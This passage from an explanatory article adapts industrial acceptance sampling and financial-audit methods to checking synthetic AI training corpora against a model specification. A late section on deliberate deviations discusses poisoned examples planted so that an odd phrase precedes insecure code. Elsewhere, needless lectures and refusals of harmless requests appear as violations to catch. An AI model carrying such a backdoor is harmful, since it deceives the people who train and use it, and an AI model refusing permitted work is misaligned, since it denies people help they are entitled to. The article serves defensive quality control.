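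The producer's risk is the probability that a batch exactly at the acceptable rate fails, and the consumer's risk is the probability that a batch exactly at the rejectable rate passes. The names come from trade, but Dodge and Romig count anyone who receives the product next as a consumer, including another department of the same factory. In an AI company, the producer might be the team that runs the generator and the consumer the team that trains the model. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter on the method with worked code, gives 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's as the standard values.

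The plan itself consists of two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c, which is the most violations the sample may contain if the batch is to pass. For a large batch with violation rate p, the probability of acceptance is approximately

e^(−np) × (1 + np + (np)²/2 + ... + (np)^c/c!)

where each term in the brackets corresponds to one possible number of violations, from none up to c. This is the Poisson approximation, which is very accurate when violations are rare. A graph of this probability against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through the curve for a sample of 52 with at most three defects: a batch with 3% defects passes 93% of the time, one with 7% about half the time, and one with 12% still passes 11.5% of the time. An ideal curve would drop straight from certain acceptance to certain rejection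 at a single rate, but only full inspection achieves that. Larger samples make the drop steeper.

### Finding the smallest plan

Suppose a developer sets the acceptable rate at 0.1% and the rejectable rate at 0.5%, with the standard risks. Many combinations of n and c satisfy both requirements, and the developer wants the one with the least reading. Klie and colleagues describe a systematic search for it:

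1. Start with an acceptance number of zero.
2. Find the largest sample with which a batch at the acceptable rate still passes at least 95% of the time.
3. Find the smallest sample with which a batch at the rejectable rate passes at most 10% of the time.
4. If the sample from step 3 is no larger than the one from step 2, use it. Otherwise raise the acceptance number by one and return to step 2.

| Violations allowed | Largest sample that is fair to a 0.1% batch | Smallest sample that stops a 0.5% batch |
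|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 461 |
| 1 | 355 | 778 |
| 2 | 818 | 1,064 |
| 3 | 1,366 | 1,336 |

The requirements conflict in the first three rows. With no violations allowed, for example, reviewers need to read 461 examples to catch bad batches, but reading more than 51 would already reject too many good ones. Allowing three violations resolves the conflict. Reviewers would then read about 1,336 examples and accept the batch if at most three are violations, which takes one person about 45 hours at two minutes per example. The sample sizes are rounded Poisson figures, and exact calculation changes them by an example or two.

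Passing does not show that a batch meets the acceptable rate. Three violations in 1,336 readings are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.58%. Klie and colleagues misstate this when they write that an accepted batch is below the acceptable rate "with a chance of β", their symbol for the consumer's risk. The consumer's risk is the probability that the plan accepts a batch at the rejectable rate, not the probability that an accepted batch is good or bad. A developer that wants a consumer's risk of 5%, to match the usual 95% confidence, has to read about 1,831 examples and can allow up to four violations.

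### The cost of allowing no violations

The plan in the top row of the table may suit a developer who cares only about stopping bad batches. It allows no violations in 461 readings, and it gives a batch with a 0.5% violation rate the same 10% chance of passing with about a third of the reading. However, it is much more likely to reject good batches.

| True violation rate | Batches accepted, 1,336 readings and at most 3 violations | Batches accepted, 461 readings and no violations |
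|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.5% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 72% | 40% |
| 0.3% | 43% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |

Out of 1,000 batches at the acceptable rate, the zero-violation plan rejects about 369 and the other plan about 47. Even at half the acceptable rate, the zero-violation plan rejects one batch in five.

Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors would check every remaining piece in a rejected batch, so strict plans led to many more inspections. In their example, batches of 1,000 pieces usually have 0.45% defects, and the plan must stop batches with 3%. Inspecting 75 pieces and allowing no defects leads to an average of 340 inspections per batch because the sample often fails, compared with 205 when inspectors sample 170 pieces and allow two defects. The difference grows with the size of the batch. For a batch of 100,000 examples with a 0.1% violation rate,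 reading every example after a rejection results in an average of about 37,200 readings under the zero-violation plan and 5,950 under the plan that allows three.

### Reading in stages

The single-sample plan requires 1,336 readings even for a batch with no violations or one full of them, although reviewers could have recognised either much sooner. Double sampling saves some of this work by having reviewers take a smaller sample first and another only if the result is unclear.

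*Values Used in Deriving Double-Sampling Plans with a Specified p1 and p2*, a University of York table for the standard risks, includes a plan for rejectable rates about five times the acceptable rate. Here, reviewers first read 695 examples. They accept the batch if they find no violations and reject it if they find four or more. If they find one, two or three, they read another 695 examples and accept the batch if the total is no more than three. At the acceptable rate, they need the second sample about half the time, so they read an average of 695 + 0.495 × 695, or about 1,040 examples.

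During World War II, the mathematician Abraham Wald took the idea to its limit with a test that allows a decision after every observation. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts that a US Navy captain had complained that a planned test of 1,000 or more firings was wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see the answer much earlier. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to Wald.

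Wald's sequential test tracks the ratio of the probability of the results so far if the violation rate is 0.5% to their probability if it is 0.1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each violation multiplies it by 5, because a violation is five times as probable at the higher rate. Each compliant example multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. Reviewers reject the batch when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18, accept it when the ratio falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.105, and otherwise read another example.

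Reviewers can use precomputed thresholds instead of calculating the ratio each time. They accept a batch after 562 readings if they have found no violations, and each violation they find postpones acceptance by about 402 readings. One violation is never enough to reject a batch, but they reject it if they find two within the first 83 readings, three within the first 486, four within the first 888, and so on.

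| True violation rate | Single sample | Double sample, average | Sequential test, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,336 | 695 | 562 |
| 0.1% | 1,336 | 1,040 | 870 |
| 0.25% | 1,336 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 0.5% | 1,336 | 1,050 | 720 |
| Most that one batch can need | 1,336 | 1,390 | No fixed limit |

Wald's approximate formula gives lower averages for the sequential test, 831 readings at a violation rate of 0.1% and 586 at 0.5%. It assumes that the likelihood ratio stops exactly at its limits, but each violation multiplies the ratio by five and can take it well past the upper limit of 18.

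Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower risks needs fewer observations on average than the sequential test at either of the two chosen rates. The proof does not cover rates in between, where the sequential test loses most of its advantage. If a batch's true rate is about 0.25%, the ratio can stay between its limits for a long time. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the number of observations reaches the size of the single sample, then applying that sample's acceptance number.

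Sequential plans suit synthetic corpora fairly well. According to ISO (2006), ordinary plans require such large samples at very low defect rates that some users accept higher risks or give up on acceptance sampling. *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a summary from the British standards body BSI, recommends sequential plans mainly for a stable process, but allows them for an isolated batch that is large and has an expected defect rate well below 10%. The extra bookkeeping is a real drawback on a factory floor but trivial for software that hands examples to reviewers one at a time. However, a developer can't compute an ordinary upper bound on the defect rate from the result, because when the reading stopped depended on what reviewers found. The developer needs a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of intervals that stays valid whenever the reading stops.

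### Acceptance sampling for language data

Klie and colleagues believe they were the first to apply acceptance sampling to data annotation. For batches of 1,000 items, they compared it with the usual approach of estimating the error rate with a confidence interval, under two sets of requirements. The strict set had an acceptable error rate of 1%, a rejectable rate of 3%, risks of 1% and 10%, and a confidence interval margin of one percentage point. The relaxed set had an acceptable rate of 2%, a rejectable rate of 5%, risks of 5% and 20%, and a margin of two points. Confidence intervals almost always required the most readings, about twice as many as a sequential test with a cap on its length, which is where the paper's headline saving of up to 50% comes from.

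They then simulated the plans 1,000 times on two existing datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news sentences with names marked, 6.4% of sentences contain an error. Under the strict requirements, the capped sequential test needed 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a single sample and at least 803 for a confidence interval, and nearly every run rejected the data. The IMDB film reviews have an error rate of 2%, which is inside the strict indifference zone, and the verdicts were inconclusive. The sequential test still averaged fewer readings than a single sample, 462 compared with 682. Under the relaxed requirements, a confidence interval could need 260 readings, compared with 305 for a single-sample plan.

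The 50% saving arises partly because an acceptance plan only gives a decision to accept or reject the batch, while a two-sided interval shows how high the error rate is. The single-sample plan saves nothing compared with a one-sided upper bound, because accepting a batch with at most three violations in 1,336 readings is the same as requiring a 90% upper bound of no more than 0.5%. The gains over that bound come from stopping early and from choosing a sample size that also protects good batches from rejection.

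Klie and colleagues list other conditions. One is that errors are independent, but this is unnecessary when the sample is drawn at random from a finished batch. Sequential tests work well only if most batches fall outside the indifference zone. Klie and colleagues did not try the method in a live annotation project, but they provide a Python package that computes the plans. Related sampling arguments have since appeared in the 2026 papers by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari and by Mandap and colleagues. The synthetic-data projects described earlier do not report using acceptance plans.

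### What counts as a batch

In a factory, a batch might be an hour's or a day's production. Dodge and Romig say that its pieces should come from a common source and, as far as anyone can judge, be produced under the same essential conditions. They advise against combining pieces when a change in raw materials or methods has probably made their quality differ. *7 CFR Part 43*, a set of US government rules on sampling, defines a lot, or batch, in nearly the same words.

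For a generator, the conditions include the model version, the prompts, the section of the specification that the prompts quote, and any filter applied afterwards. A change to any of these should start a new batch. Suppose an engineer edits a prompt late in a run. The old prompt produced 90,000 examples with no violations, and the new one produced 10,000 with a violation rate of 2%. The combined rate is 0.2%, and the plan with 1,336 readings accepts the combined batch 72% of the time. The same plan practically never accepts the 10,000 new examples when they are tested alone.

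Smaller batches require more reading in total, because each one needs nearly as large a sample as a big batch. If the developer divides the corpus of 10 million into 100 batches, single-sample plans require 133,600 readings, or a little over two years of one person's work. With 1,000 batches, the work would take more than 22 years. A developer that changes its prompts every day will have to group some changes together, but it should separate at least those that could plausibly alter how the model reads a clause.

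### What to do with a rejected batch

Dodge and Romig's rule of inspecting the rest of a rejected batch and correcting every defect comes with a useful guarantee. Accepted batches keep their violations, apart from the few that reviewers corrected in the sample, while rejected batches end up with none. The average outgoing rate is therefore

p × P(accept) × (N − n)/N

where N is the batch size. It is low if the incoming batches are good, and also if they are very bad, since reviewers then reject and clean nearly all of them. In between it reaches a maximum, which inspectors call the average outgoing quality limit. For the plan with 1,336 readings the maximum is about 0.145%, and it occurs when incoming batches have a rate of about 0.22%. However bad the generator is, then, the corrected corpus of 10 million should contain no more than about 14,500 violations on average.

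People can't realistically do this for text. Reading one batch of 100,000 examples takes over 3,300 hours, and the guarantee holds only if they miss nothing. A developer will more likely discard the batch and generate another, which takes some computing time but no reading until the next sample. The zero-violation plan then becomes the one that requires less reading. At the acceptable rate, it averages about 730 readings for each batch that passes, compared with 1,400 for the plan that allows three violations.

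But discarding batches removes the limit on the outgoing rate. If an unchanged generator produces every batch with a 0.5% violation rate, each batch has a 10% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of seven passes is 52%. The batch that finally passes is no better than those the developer discarded. Drawing another sample from the same rejected batch has a similar effect, unless the plan allowed for it from the start. So after a rejection the developer should find out what went wrong, starting with the violations in the failed sample, and change the generator before trying again.

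### Separate plans for serious and trivial violations

Under a single limit for all violations, a fabricated medical fact counts the same as a needless lecture about tobacco. Inspectors commonly sort defects into critical, major and minor classes and give each class its own sampling plan. In a 1942 remark that NIST quotes, Dodge recommended varying the amount and severity of inspection with the importance of the characteristic.

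The 1,336-reading plan might suit major violations. For minor ones, such as an overlong answer, the developer might accept 1% and reject 5%. These rates are ten times those for major violations, so the sample can be about a tenth of the size, and the developer accepts the batch if 134 readings turn up at most three violations. Reviewers can use the same examples for both plans, checking all 1,336 for major violations and a random 134 of them for minor ones too. A batch exactly at the acceptable rate for both classes has roughly a 9% chance of failing at least one plan, so with more classes the developer will reject more good batches unless they adjust the risks.

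Critical violations, such as an answer that helps someone plan an attack, are much harder to control by sampling. Limiting them to fewer than ten in a batch of 100,000, with a 10% consumer's risk, requires reading about 20,600 examples and finding no violations. Across 100 batches, that is about two million readings. Dodge and Romig warned that sampling may not be suitable for characteristics of vital importance if full inspection is feasible. For a text corpus, full inspection has to mean that a model reads every example and people check what it flags.

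### Deming's objection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work on quality in manufacturing, thought industry relied far too much on inspection. In *Inspection is too late*, Hunter quotes his argument that by the time anyone inspects a product, "the quality, good or bad, is already in the product." Deming's third point for managers, as listed in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, is to end the need for mass inspection by building quality in from the start.

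If a stable generator gives each example an independent 0.1% chance of being a violation, the plan with 1,336 readings will reject about five of every 100 large batches. The rejected batches will be no worse than the accepted ones, because the violations in a sample carry no information about the rest of the batch. Deming concluded that the cheapest policy for a stable process is to inspect either everything or nothing, depending on the defect rate, the cost of inspecting an item and the cost of letting a defect through. At a rate of 0.1%, reading everything is worthwhile only if one violation does more harm than the cost of 1,000 readings, or about 33 hours of work.

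Acceptance sampling is more useful when batches differ, as generated batches often do because developers keep changing prompts and models. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes enumerative studies, which count how many units of a fixed set belong to some class, from analytic studies, which aim to improve what a process will produce in future. Whether to train on the 10 million examples that already exist is an enumerative question, and improving the generator cannot answer it. Deming's objection applies when a developer treats passing batches as evidence that the generator needs no work.

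Defenders of the method also argue that rejection improves the process indirectly. ISO (1991) describes the "economic and psychological pressure" that rejected batches put on a supplier, and Dodge and Romig reported that the cost of fully inspecting bad batches pushed factories to control quality during production. This pressure may be weak inside an AI company, where the team that writes the prompts can discard a batch and generate another almost for free. The military's later Standard 105D increased the pressure on suppliers by requiring inspectors to switch to a stricter plan after two rejections in five consecutive batches. Inspectors could return to the normal plan only after five acceptances in a row. A developer could apply the same rule to each prompt, and stop using any prompt whose batches keep failing until someone repairs it.

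## What financial auditing adds

Financial auditors, like factory inspectors, usually check a sample of transactions and draw a conclusion about the rest. Their usual samples are far too small for a training corpus, but their methods address problems that acceptance sampling does not. Auditors give large records more weight than small ones, count partial errors, and have to find out why each error happened. With recent statistical methods for audits, reviewers can also stop sampling at any point without losing the statistical guarantee.

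### Attribute and discovery sampling

Companies use internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must sign every payment voucher, to prevent mistakes in their accounts. To test this control, an auditor draws vouchers at random, counts those without a signature, and infers how often staff ignored the rule. Auditors call this attribute sampling. According to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' institute (AICPA), every deviation from a control counts equally, whatever the size of the payment.

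The auditor calculates the sample size from the confidence level, the tolerable rate, and the expected deviation rate. The expected rate allows for a few deviations in the sample, much as an acceptance number does. At 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the AICPA guide gives a sample of 59 vouchers if the auditor expects no deviations, 93 if the expected rate is 1%, and 361 if it is 3%. The guide adds that samples as large as 361 are unlikely to be worth their cost.

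Discovery sampling is attribute sampling with an expected deviation rate of zero. It suits deviations so serious that a single one would change the auditor's plans, such as a payment to an invented supplier. If the auditor finds one, they stop sampling and investigate. The plan that requires 2,995 clean readings for a limit of 0.1% is a discovery sample.

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large international accounting firms, five of which gave figures for their tests of controls. The firms nearly always planned for no deviations, set the tolerable deviation rate between 5% and 10%, and mostly used 90% to 95% confidence. These values give samples of 22 to 59 items. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), written for audits of US housing programmes, sets similar minimum sample sizes of 25 to 65.

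In a corpus of 10 million examples, a 5% violation rate would mean 500,000 violations, 50 times as many as a 0.1% limit allows. If the developer is worried about 250 similar violations, a 5% limit is 2,000 times too loose.

Auditors also have rules for awkward cases, which apply to training data better than their sample sizes do. An auditor who can't examine a selected item, perhaps because the voucher is missing, normally counts it as a deviation. Likewise, an example that no reviewer can judge, such as a conversation in a language none of them reads, should count as a violation. The AICPA guide also warns that a conclusion covers only the records from which the auditor drew the sample. Auditors who sample a filing cabinet learn nothing about vouchers that someone has removed from it. A developer should therefore sample the file that the training run will read, after all filtering and mixing.

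### Why auditors can accept loose limits

A payment can be correct even if a required signature is missing. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US audit regulator's standard on sampling, says that a given rate of deviations from a control normally leads to a lower rate of errors in the accounts. In a corpus, the closest equivalent to a missing signature is an example that skipped the final rewriting step, which may still follow the specification. An example that violates the specification is more like a wrong amount in the accounts.

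Auditors base their limit for wrong amounts on materiality. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* cites the accounting profession's definition, under which an error is material if it would probably change or influence the judgement of a reasonable person who relied on the accounts. The auditor then sets a tolerable misstatement for each account, low enough that errors in several accounts should not add up to a material one. The equivalent for a developer would be the amount of bad data that changes the trained model enough to matter. Experiments with mixtures of good and bad data have not yet produced consistent estimates of that amount.

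Auditors also rely on other evidence besides the sample. The PCAOB standard expresses this as a product of risks:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × sampling risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and analytical risk is the chance that the auditor's other checks, such as a comparison with last year's figures, miss it. Suppose the auditor will accept an overall risk of 5% and puts the inherent risk at 100%, the control risk at 50% and the analytical risk at 30%. The sample can then have a 33% risk of missing the error, because 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 0.05. One firm in the survey by Christensen and colleagues accepts samples with only 30% confidence when its other evidence is strong.

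When a model has already rewritten and scored every example, the same argument justifies a smaller sample only if the checks fail independently, because it multiplies their risks. Independence is unlikely if one model wrote, rewrote and judged the corpus. Human reading is often the only check in the pipeline that doesn't share the model's errors, so there is little reason to lower its confidence level.

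### Sampling by money instead of by item

Most companies' accounts contain a few very large amounts and many small ones, and a simple random sample can easily miss the large ones. Errors are also rare, which makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. The National Academies chapter describes a study by Neter and Loebbecke, who drew samples of 100 from populations built from real audit data. When 0.5% of items contained errors, one standard type of interval, designed to contain the true total 95.4% of the time, did so only 21% to 31% of the time.

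In the late 1950s, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells began looking for a better method. With Frederick Stephan of Princeton University, he developed what auditors now call monetary-unit sampling, and van Heerden devised a similar procedure independently. The method treats each dollar, rather than each invoice or account, as a sampling unit. The AICPA guide explains it with accounts that total $500,000:

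1. The auditor sets a tolerable error, here $15,000.
2. Dividing this by 3, the factor for 95% confidence with no expected errors, gives a sampling interval of $5,000. This is the rule of three again, and it leads to 100 draws.
3. The auditor picks a random starting point between 1 and 5,000, say 2,000.
4. The auditor adds up the accounts one after another and selects those that contain the 2,000th dollar, the 7,000th, the 12,000th, and so on.
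5. The auditor checks the whole of each selected account.

An account of $2,500 has a 50% chance of selection, and the auditor is certain to select any account of $5,000 or more.

### Weighting a corpus by tokens or repetitions

In a corpus, the natural unit is the token, because a long example usually gives a model more text to learn from than a short one. Suppose five conversations total 10,000 tokens, the sampling interval is 2,500 tokens, and the random start is 1,200. The reviewer then draws tokens 1,200, 3,700, 6,200 and 8,700.

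| Conversation | Length in tokens | Place in the running total | Chance of selection | Tokens drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1 to 400 | 16% | None |
| B | 2,600 | 401 to 3,000 | 100% | 1,200 |
| C | 900 | 3,001 to 3,900 | 36% | 3,700 |
| D | 5,500 | 3,901 to 9,400 | 100% | 6,200 and 8,700 |
| E | 600 | 9,401 to 10,000 | 24% | None |

The reviewer reads conversations B, C and D in full and counts D twice. The upper bound from such a sample applies to the share of tokens that belong to violations, not the share of examples.

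Weighting by repetition can matter more. Suppose a developer shows the model 100,000 of its 10 million examples ten times each and the rest once, so the model sees 10.9 million examples, counting repeats. If the only violations are 2,000 of the repeated examples, the violation rate is 0.02% of the corpus but 0.18% of what the model sees. A simple random sample of 2,995 examples has a 55% chance of containing no violations. A sample of the same size that gives repeated examples ten times the weight has a 0.4% chance.

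Token weighting has drawbacks, though. It selects longer examples more often, and they take longer to read. If half of the examples have 250 tokens and half have 1,250, the average in a token-weighted sample is about 1,080 instead of 750, so reading takes 44% longer. Token weighting is also poor at finding responses that break a rule by saying too little. The AICPA guide says that the method is designed mainly to find overstated amounts, because an understated account is less likely to be selected. The same is true of a one-line refusal of a harmless request, which may have a tenth of the tokens of the helpful answer that the specification requires.

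Omissions are even harder to find. The PCAOB notes that auditors can't detect unrecorded transactions by sampling the recorded ones. Likewise, if the generator wrote nothing for some clause, sampling the corpus for violations won't reveal the gap.

Taking every 5,000th dollar or token can also produce an unrepresentative sample if the file has a regular pattern. In the AICPA guide's example, a construction company lists its staff in teams of ten, each with a crew leader and nine workers. An auditor who selects every tenth name gets either all the crew leaders or none. A generated corpus may have a similar pattern, such as one summary after every nine conversations. Reviewers can avoid the problem by drawing each token independently at random, which is easy with a computer.

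### Partial errors and the Stringer bound

An account can be partly wrong. If the books show $100 and the customer really owes $30, the error is 70% of the recorded amount, a percentage auditors call the taint. With a sampling interval of $5,000, the auditor assumes 70% of the money in that interval is wrong and projects an error of $3,500.

The Stringer bound turns a set of taints into an upper bound. In an ordinary bound, the multiplier starts at 3.00 and each error adds a smaller amount than the one before: 1.75, then 1.55, then 1.46. Stringer's method multiplies each of these amounts by a taint, starting with the largest:

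upper bound = (3.00 + 1.75 × t₁ + 1.55 × t₂ + 1.46 × t₃ + ...) / n

where t₁ is the largest taint, t₂ the next largest, and so on. Suppose reviewers draw 3,000 tokens at random and find three examples that break a clause, one throughout, one in 40% of its text and one in 10%. The bound is (3.00 + 1.75 + 0.62 + 0.15)/3,000, or 0.18% of the tokens. If all three counted as complete violations, it would be 0.26%.

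Partial errors can't bring the bound below 3/n, because the method assumes that any errors outside the sample could be complete ones. This minimum often makes up most of the bound. In one of the AICPA guide's examples, an auditor checks 281 of a bank's commercial loans and finds two overstated, by $920 in total. The upper limit at 90% confidence is $43,735, of which $40,000 would apply even if the sample had contained no errors.

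Auditors used the Stringer bound even though, according to the National Academies chapter written in the late 1980s, nobody had proved that it always reaches its stated confidence level or satisfactorily explained why it should work. In simulations it did reach that level, but it was often too conservative.

Deciding what a taint means is the harder problem for a training corpus. An invented drug dose might take up 20 tokens of an 800-token answer, a taint of 2.5%, but it makes the whole answer dangerous. Taints work better for faults that grow with length, such as padding or an unwanted tone. A developer who uses them should write the scoring rules before anyone reads the sample, and count any serious violation as a 100% taint.

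### Stopping when the result looks good

Reviewers who see their results as they come in will be tempted to stop at a convenient moment. Christensen and colleagues found a mild form of this in accounting firms. Two of the six firms said that an auditor who finds a deviation may double the sample and accept the control if no more turn up. For a plan with 22 items and a tolerable rate of 10%, doing this after a single deviation raises the risk of accepting a control with exactly that deviation rate from 9.8% to 12.2%, and more chances to pass would raise it further.

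The ordinary 95% upper bound on the violation rate assumes a fixed sample size, so it is no longer valid if reviewers use the results to decide when to stop. Suppose they recalculate the bound after every example and stop as soon as it falls to 0.1%. They stop at 2,995 readings if they have found no violations, at about 4,740 if they have found one, and so on. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance that they have stopped and passed the corpus is 5% by 2,995 readings, about 8% by 4,740, and about 13% by 10,500, and it keeps growing as they read more.

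Planning the stopping points beforehand solves this problem. The AICPA guide includes a four-stage plan, which auditors call stop-or-go sampling, and Wald's sequential test allows constant checking. But these plans produce a decision about limits the auditor chose in advance. A confidence sequence instead gives an interval for the rate itself after every reading, and the 95% guarantee covers all the intervals together.

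### How betting produces a confidence sequence

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) constructs confidence sequences from imaginary bets. Testing whether the violation rate could be 0.1% involves a gambler who thinks it is lower. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each example is read, bets that it will be clean. The odds are fair if the rate is 0.1%. A $1 stake wins about a tenth of a cent if the example is clean and is lost if the example is a violation.

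With fair odds, no way of betting makes money on average. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. So if it reaches $20, the developer can rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence. The developer runs the same game for every possible rate and rules out those for which the gambler reaches $20. The remaining rates form the interval. Because the theorem covers the chance of *ever* reaching $20, reviewers can check the results after each example and stop when they like.

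The gambler must decide each stake before seeing the next example, but can otherwise bet freely. The choice of stake affects how soon the developer can rule out rates of 0.1% and above:

| Share of the gambler's money at stake | Readings needed with no violations | With one violation | With two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2,995 | Never | Never |
| 80% | 3,740 | 5,750 | 7,770 |
| Half | 5,990 | 7,370 | 8,760 |
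| No betting: ordinary bound, sample size fixed beforehand | 2,995 | 4,740 | 6,300 |

A gambler who stakes everything needs exactly as many clean readings as the fixed plan, but one violation leaves them with nothing. Staking 80% requires about 25% more reading if the corpus is clean, but lets reviewers continue after a violation without having planned for it. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a developer who doesn't know how many violations to expect. Shekhar and colleagues adjust the stake based on the results so far, using an approximation to a well-known rule for making a gambler's money grow as fast as possible.

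They apply the method to a "risk-limiting financial audit", a term they adapt from election auditing. The auditor chooses a confidence level and a maximum interval width, then examines transactions until the confidence interval for the misstated share of the money is within that width. In simulations, drawing transactions in proportion to their value, as monetary-unit sampling does, required examining fewer of them than drawing uniformly, especially when a few transactions held most of the money. The method can also use an AI system's predictions of which transactions are misstated. Poor predictions don't invalidate the interval, and the method adjusts to ignore predictions that are unrelated to the real errors. However, the published results come mainly from small simulations, some with only 200 transactions.

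### A recent test on wildlife records

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tried confidence sequences on a larger set of real records. Landowners in Kenya can earn payments for wildlife on their land, and the payments depend on species labels that may be wrong. Experts had already checked the dataset's 33,403 labels, so the team could replay an audit many times and compare the results with the truth. Correcting the labels lowered the diversity score from 8.16 to 4.94.

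Their method, ATLAS, groups the records by submitted label and camera station. It predicts each group's error rate from the checks so far and assigns more expert checks to large groups where the prediction is uncertain. It then reweights the results so that groups with more checks don't distort the estimate, and calculates the confidence interval with a betting method. The team counted how many expert checks each method needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

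| Method | Guarantee | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, choosing groups by size and uncertainty | Valid whenever the auditor stops | 603 |
| ATLAS, choosing records at random | Valid whenever the auditor stops | 814 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, random choice with predictions | Valid whenever the auditor stops | 2,016 |
| An earlier confidence sequence, from 2020 | Valid whenever the auditor stops | 4,021 |
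| Textbook interval, given the true variance | Approximate, for a fixed sample size | 1,481 |
| Serfling's bound | Exact, for a fixed sample size | 4,154 |

The figures for methods that can stop at any time are medians over 100 runs. Serfling's bound is a classical formula that makes no assumptions about how common errors are. Most of the saving over the 2020 method comes from better predictions and bets, since ATLAS needed only 814 checks even when it chose records at random. Lin and colleagues also tested three public datasets, and ATLAS needed the fewest checks of the stop-anytime methods on two of them. On the third, a method from Shekhar and colleagues had a lower median than ATLAS, 233 checks against 281, but a quarter of its runs failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks.

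### What changes when errors are rare

The textbook interval needed 1,481 checks, which implies that nearly one in five of the Kenyan labels was wrong. A margin of 2 percentage points suits an error rate that high, but is too wide for a rate of 0.1%.

To estimate a rate near 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points at the same confidence, the developer would need about 4.3 million readings from a corpus of 10 million under Serfling's bound, which allows for errors as variable as coin flips. Rare errors vary much less, so the textbook formula requires only roughly 16,000 readings. A betting method also adapts to the lower variability, so it should come much closer to the textbook figure than to Serfling's. If the developer only needs to show that the rate is below 0.1%, a betting method can do so with the few thousand readings in the earlier table.

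Choosing records by their predicted error rate also becomes less useful. ATLAS uses the mistakes reviewers find to estimate where mistakes are common. After 603 random readings from a corpus with a 0.1% violation rate, there is a 55% chance that reviewers have found no violations and so have no evidence about which groups are worse. Any useful prediction then has to come from another source, such as a model run on the whole corpus. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage shrinks when groups are similar, and that they treat the experts' labels as correct. An expert error rate of 1% would matter little in their study, but it would be ten times the violation rate the developer is trying to measure.

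### The cause of each deviation

Sampling formulas treat all violations as interchangeable, but auditing standards require auditors to examine them individually. Under the version of the sampling standard published by the FRC, the British audit regulator, auditors must investigate the nature and cause of every deviation they find and consider what it means for other parts of the audit. The PCAOB, its US counterpart, tells auditors to ask whether a deviation was accidental or deliberate, and whether it came from carelessness or misunderstood instructions.

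The difference matters just as much in a corpus, since a misread clause leads to many violations of the same kind and a slip may not. Reviewers can't tell from one violation which of these happened, but they can trace it to the prompt and subtype that produced it, read twenty or so neighbouring examples, and run the prompt again several times. The extra examples come from a targeted search, so they shouldn't count towards the violation rate.

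Reviewers may be tempted to exclude a violation as a one-off. In a sample of 2,995, excluding the only violation lowers the upper bound from 0.16% to 0.10%, which may turn a failure into a pass. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530*, the New Zealand version of the standard, defines an anomaly as a deviation that is demonstrably not representative of the others. The Australian version, from the AUASB, says that anomalies are extremely rare and that auditors need a high degree of certainty before accepting one. Practice seems to be looser. Although one firm told Christensen and colleagues that it forbids auditors to exclude errors in this way, another said only that it happens in less than half of its tests of account details that use sampling.

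Auditors give a deliberate deviation more weight than its share of the sample. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* warns that fraud is unlikely to be an isolated occurrence. Even a small fraud can be significant if senior managers took part, because the auditor then has to doubt the documents and assurances they supplied. The equivalent in a corpus would be planted examples, perhaps ones in which an odd phrase always comes before insecure code.

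Finding a planted example by random sampling is also evidence that there are many more. If a corpus of 10 million contained just one, a sample of 2,995 would have a 0.03% chance of including it. With 250, about the number that changed a model's behaviour in the poisoning experiments, the chance would be only 7%. Reviewers who find one should therefore search the whole corpus for the same phrase, find out who could have changed the prompts or the files, and re-examine batches from the same source that have already passed. They shouldn't trust the records of which prompt produced which example, because whoever planted the text may have altered those too.

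## Sampling clause by clause

A corpus can pass every test described so far and still break one clause every time that clause applies. Suppose a clause about helping with violent attacks applies to 1 example in 50,000, or 200 examples in the corpus of 10 million. If all 200 are violations, they add only 0.002 percentage points to the overall violation rate, far below a limit of 0.1%. A random sample of 3,000 contains 0.06 of them on average, so reviewers have a 94% chance of seeing none.

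A bigger random sample is a poor remedy, because reviewers would have to read about 149,000 examples for a 95% chance of finding even one of the 200. If the developer knows which examples the clause applies to, one person can read all 200 in less than seven hours, with no sampling error. The PCAOB similarly advises auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk. It says they can often reduce the work on the rest by sorting it into similar groups, called strata, and sampling each one. In a training corpus, the examples to which one clause applies make a natural stratum.

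### Where the 225 clauses come from

The figure of 225 clauses in the running example comes from a test that OpenAI published in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists 225 "focus areas" in the Model Spec, each a "load-bearing clause", and tests them with 596 short conversations. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the conversations, and at least one researcher checked each for realism and whether it tested its clause.

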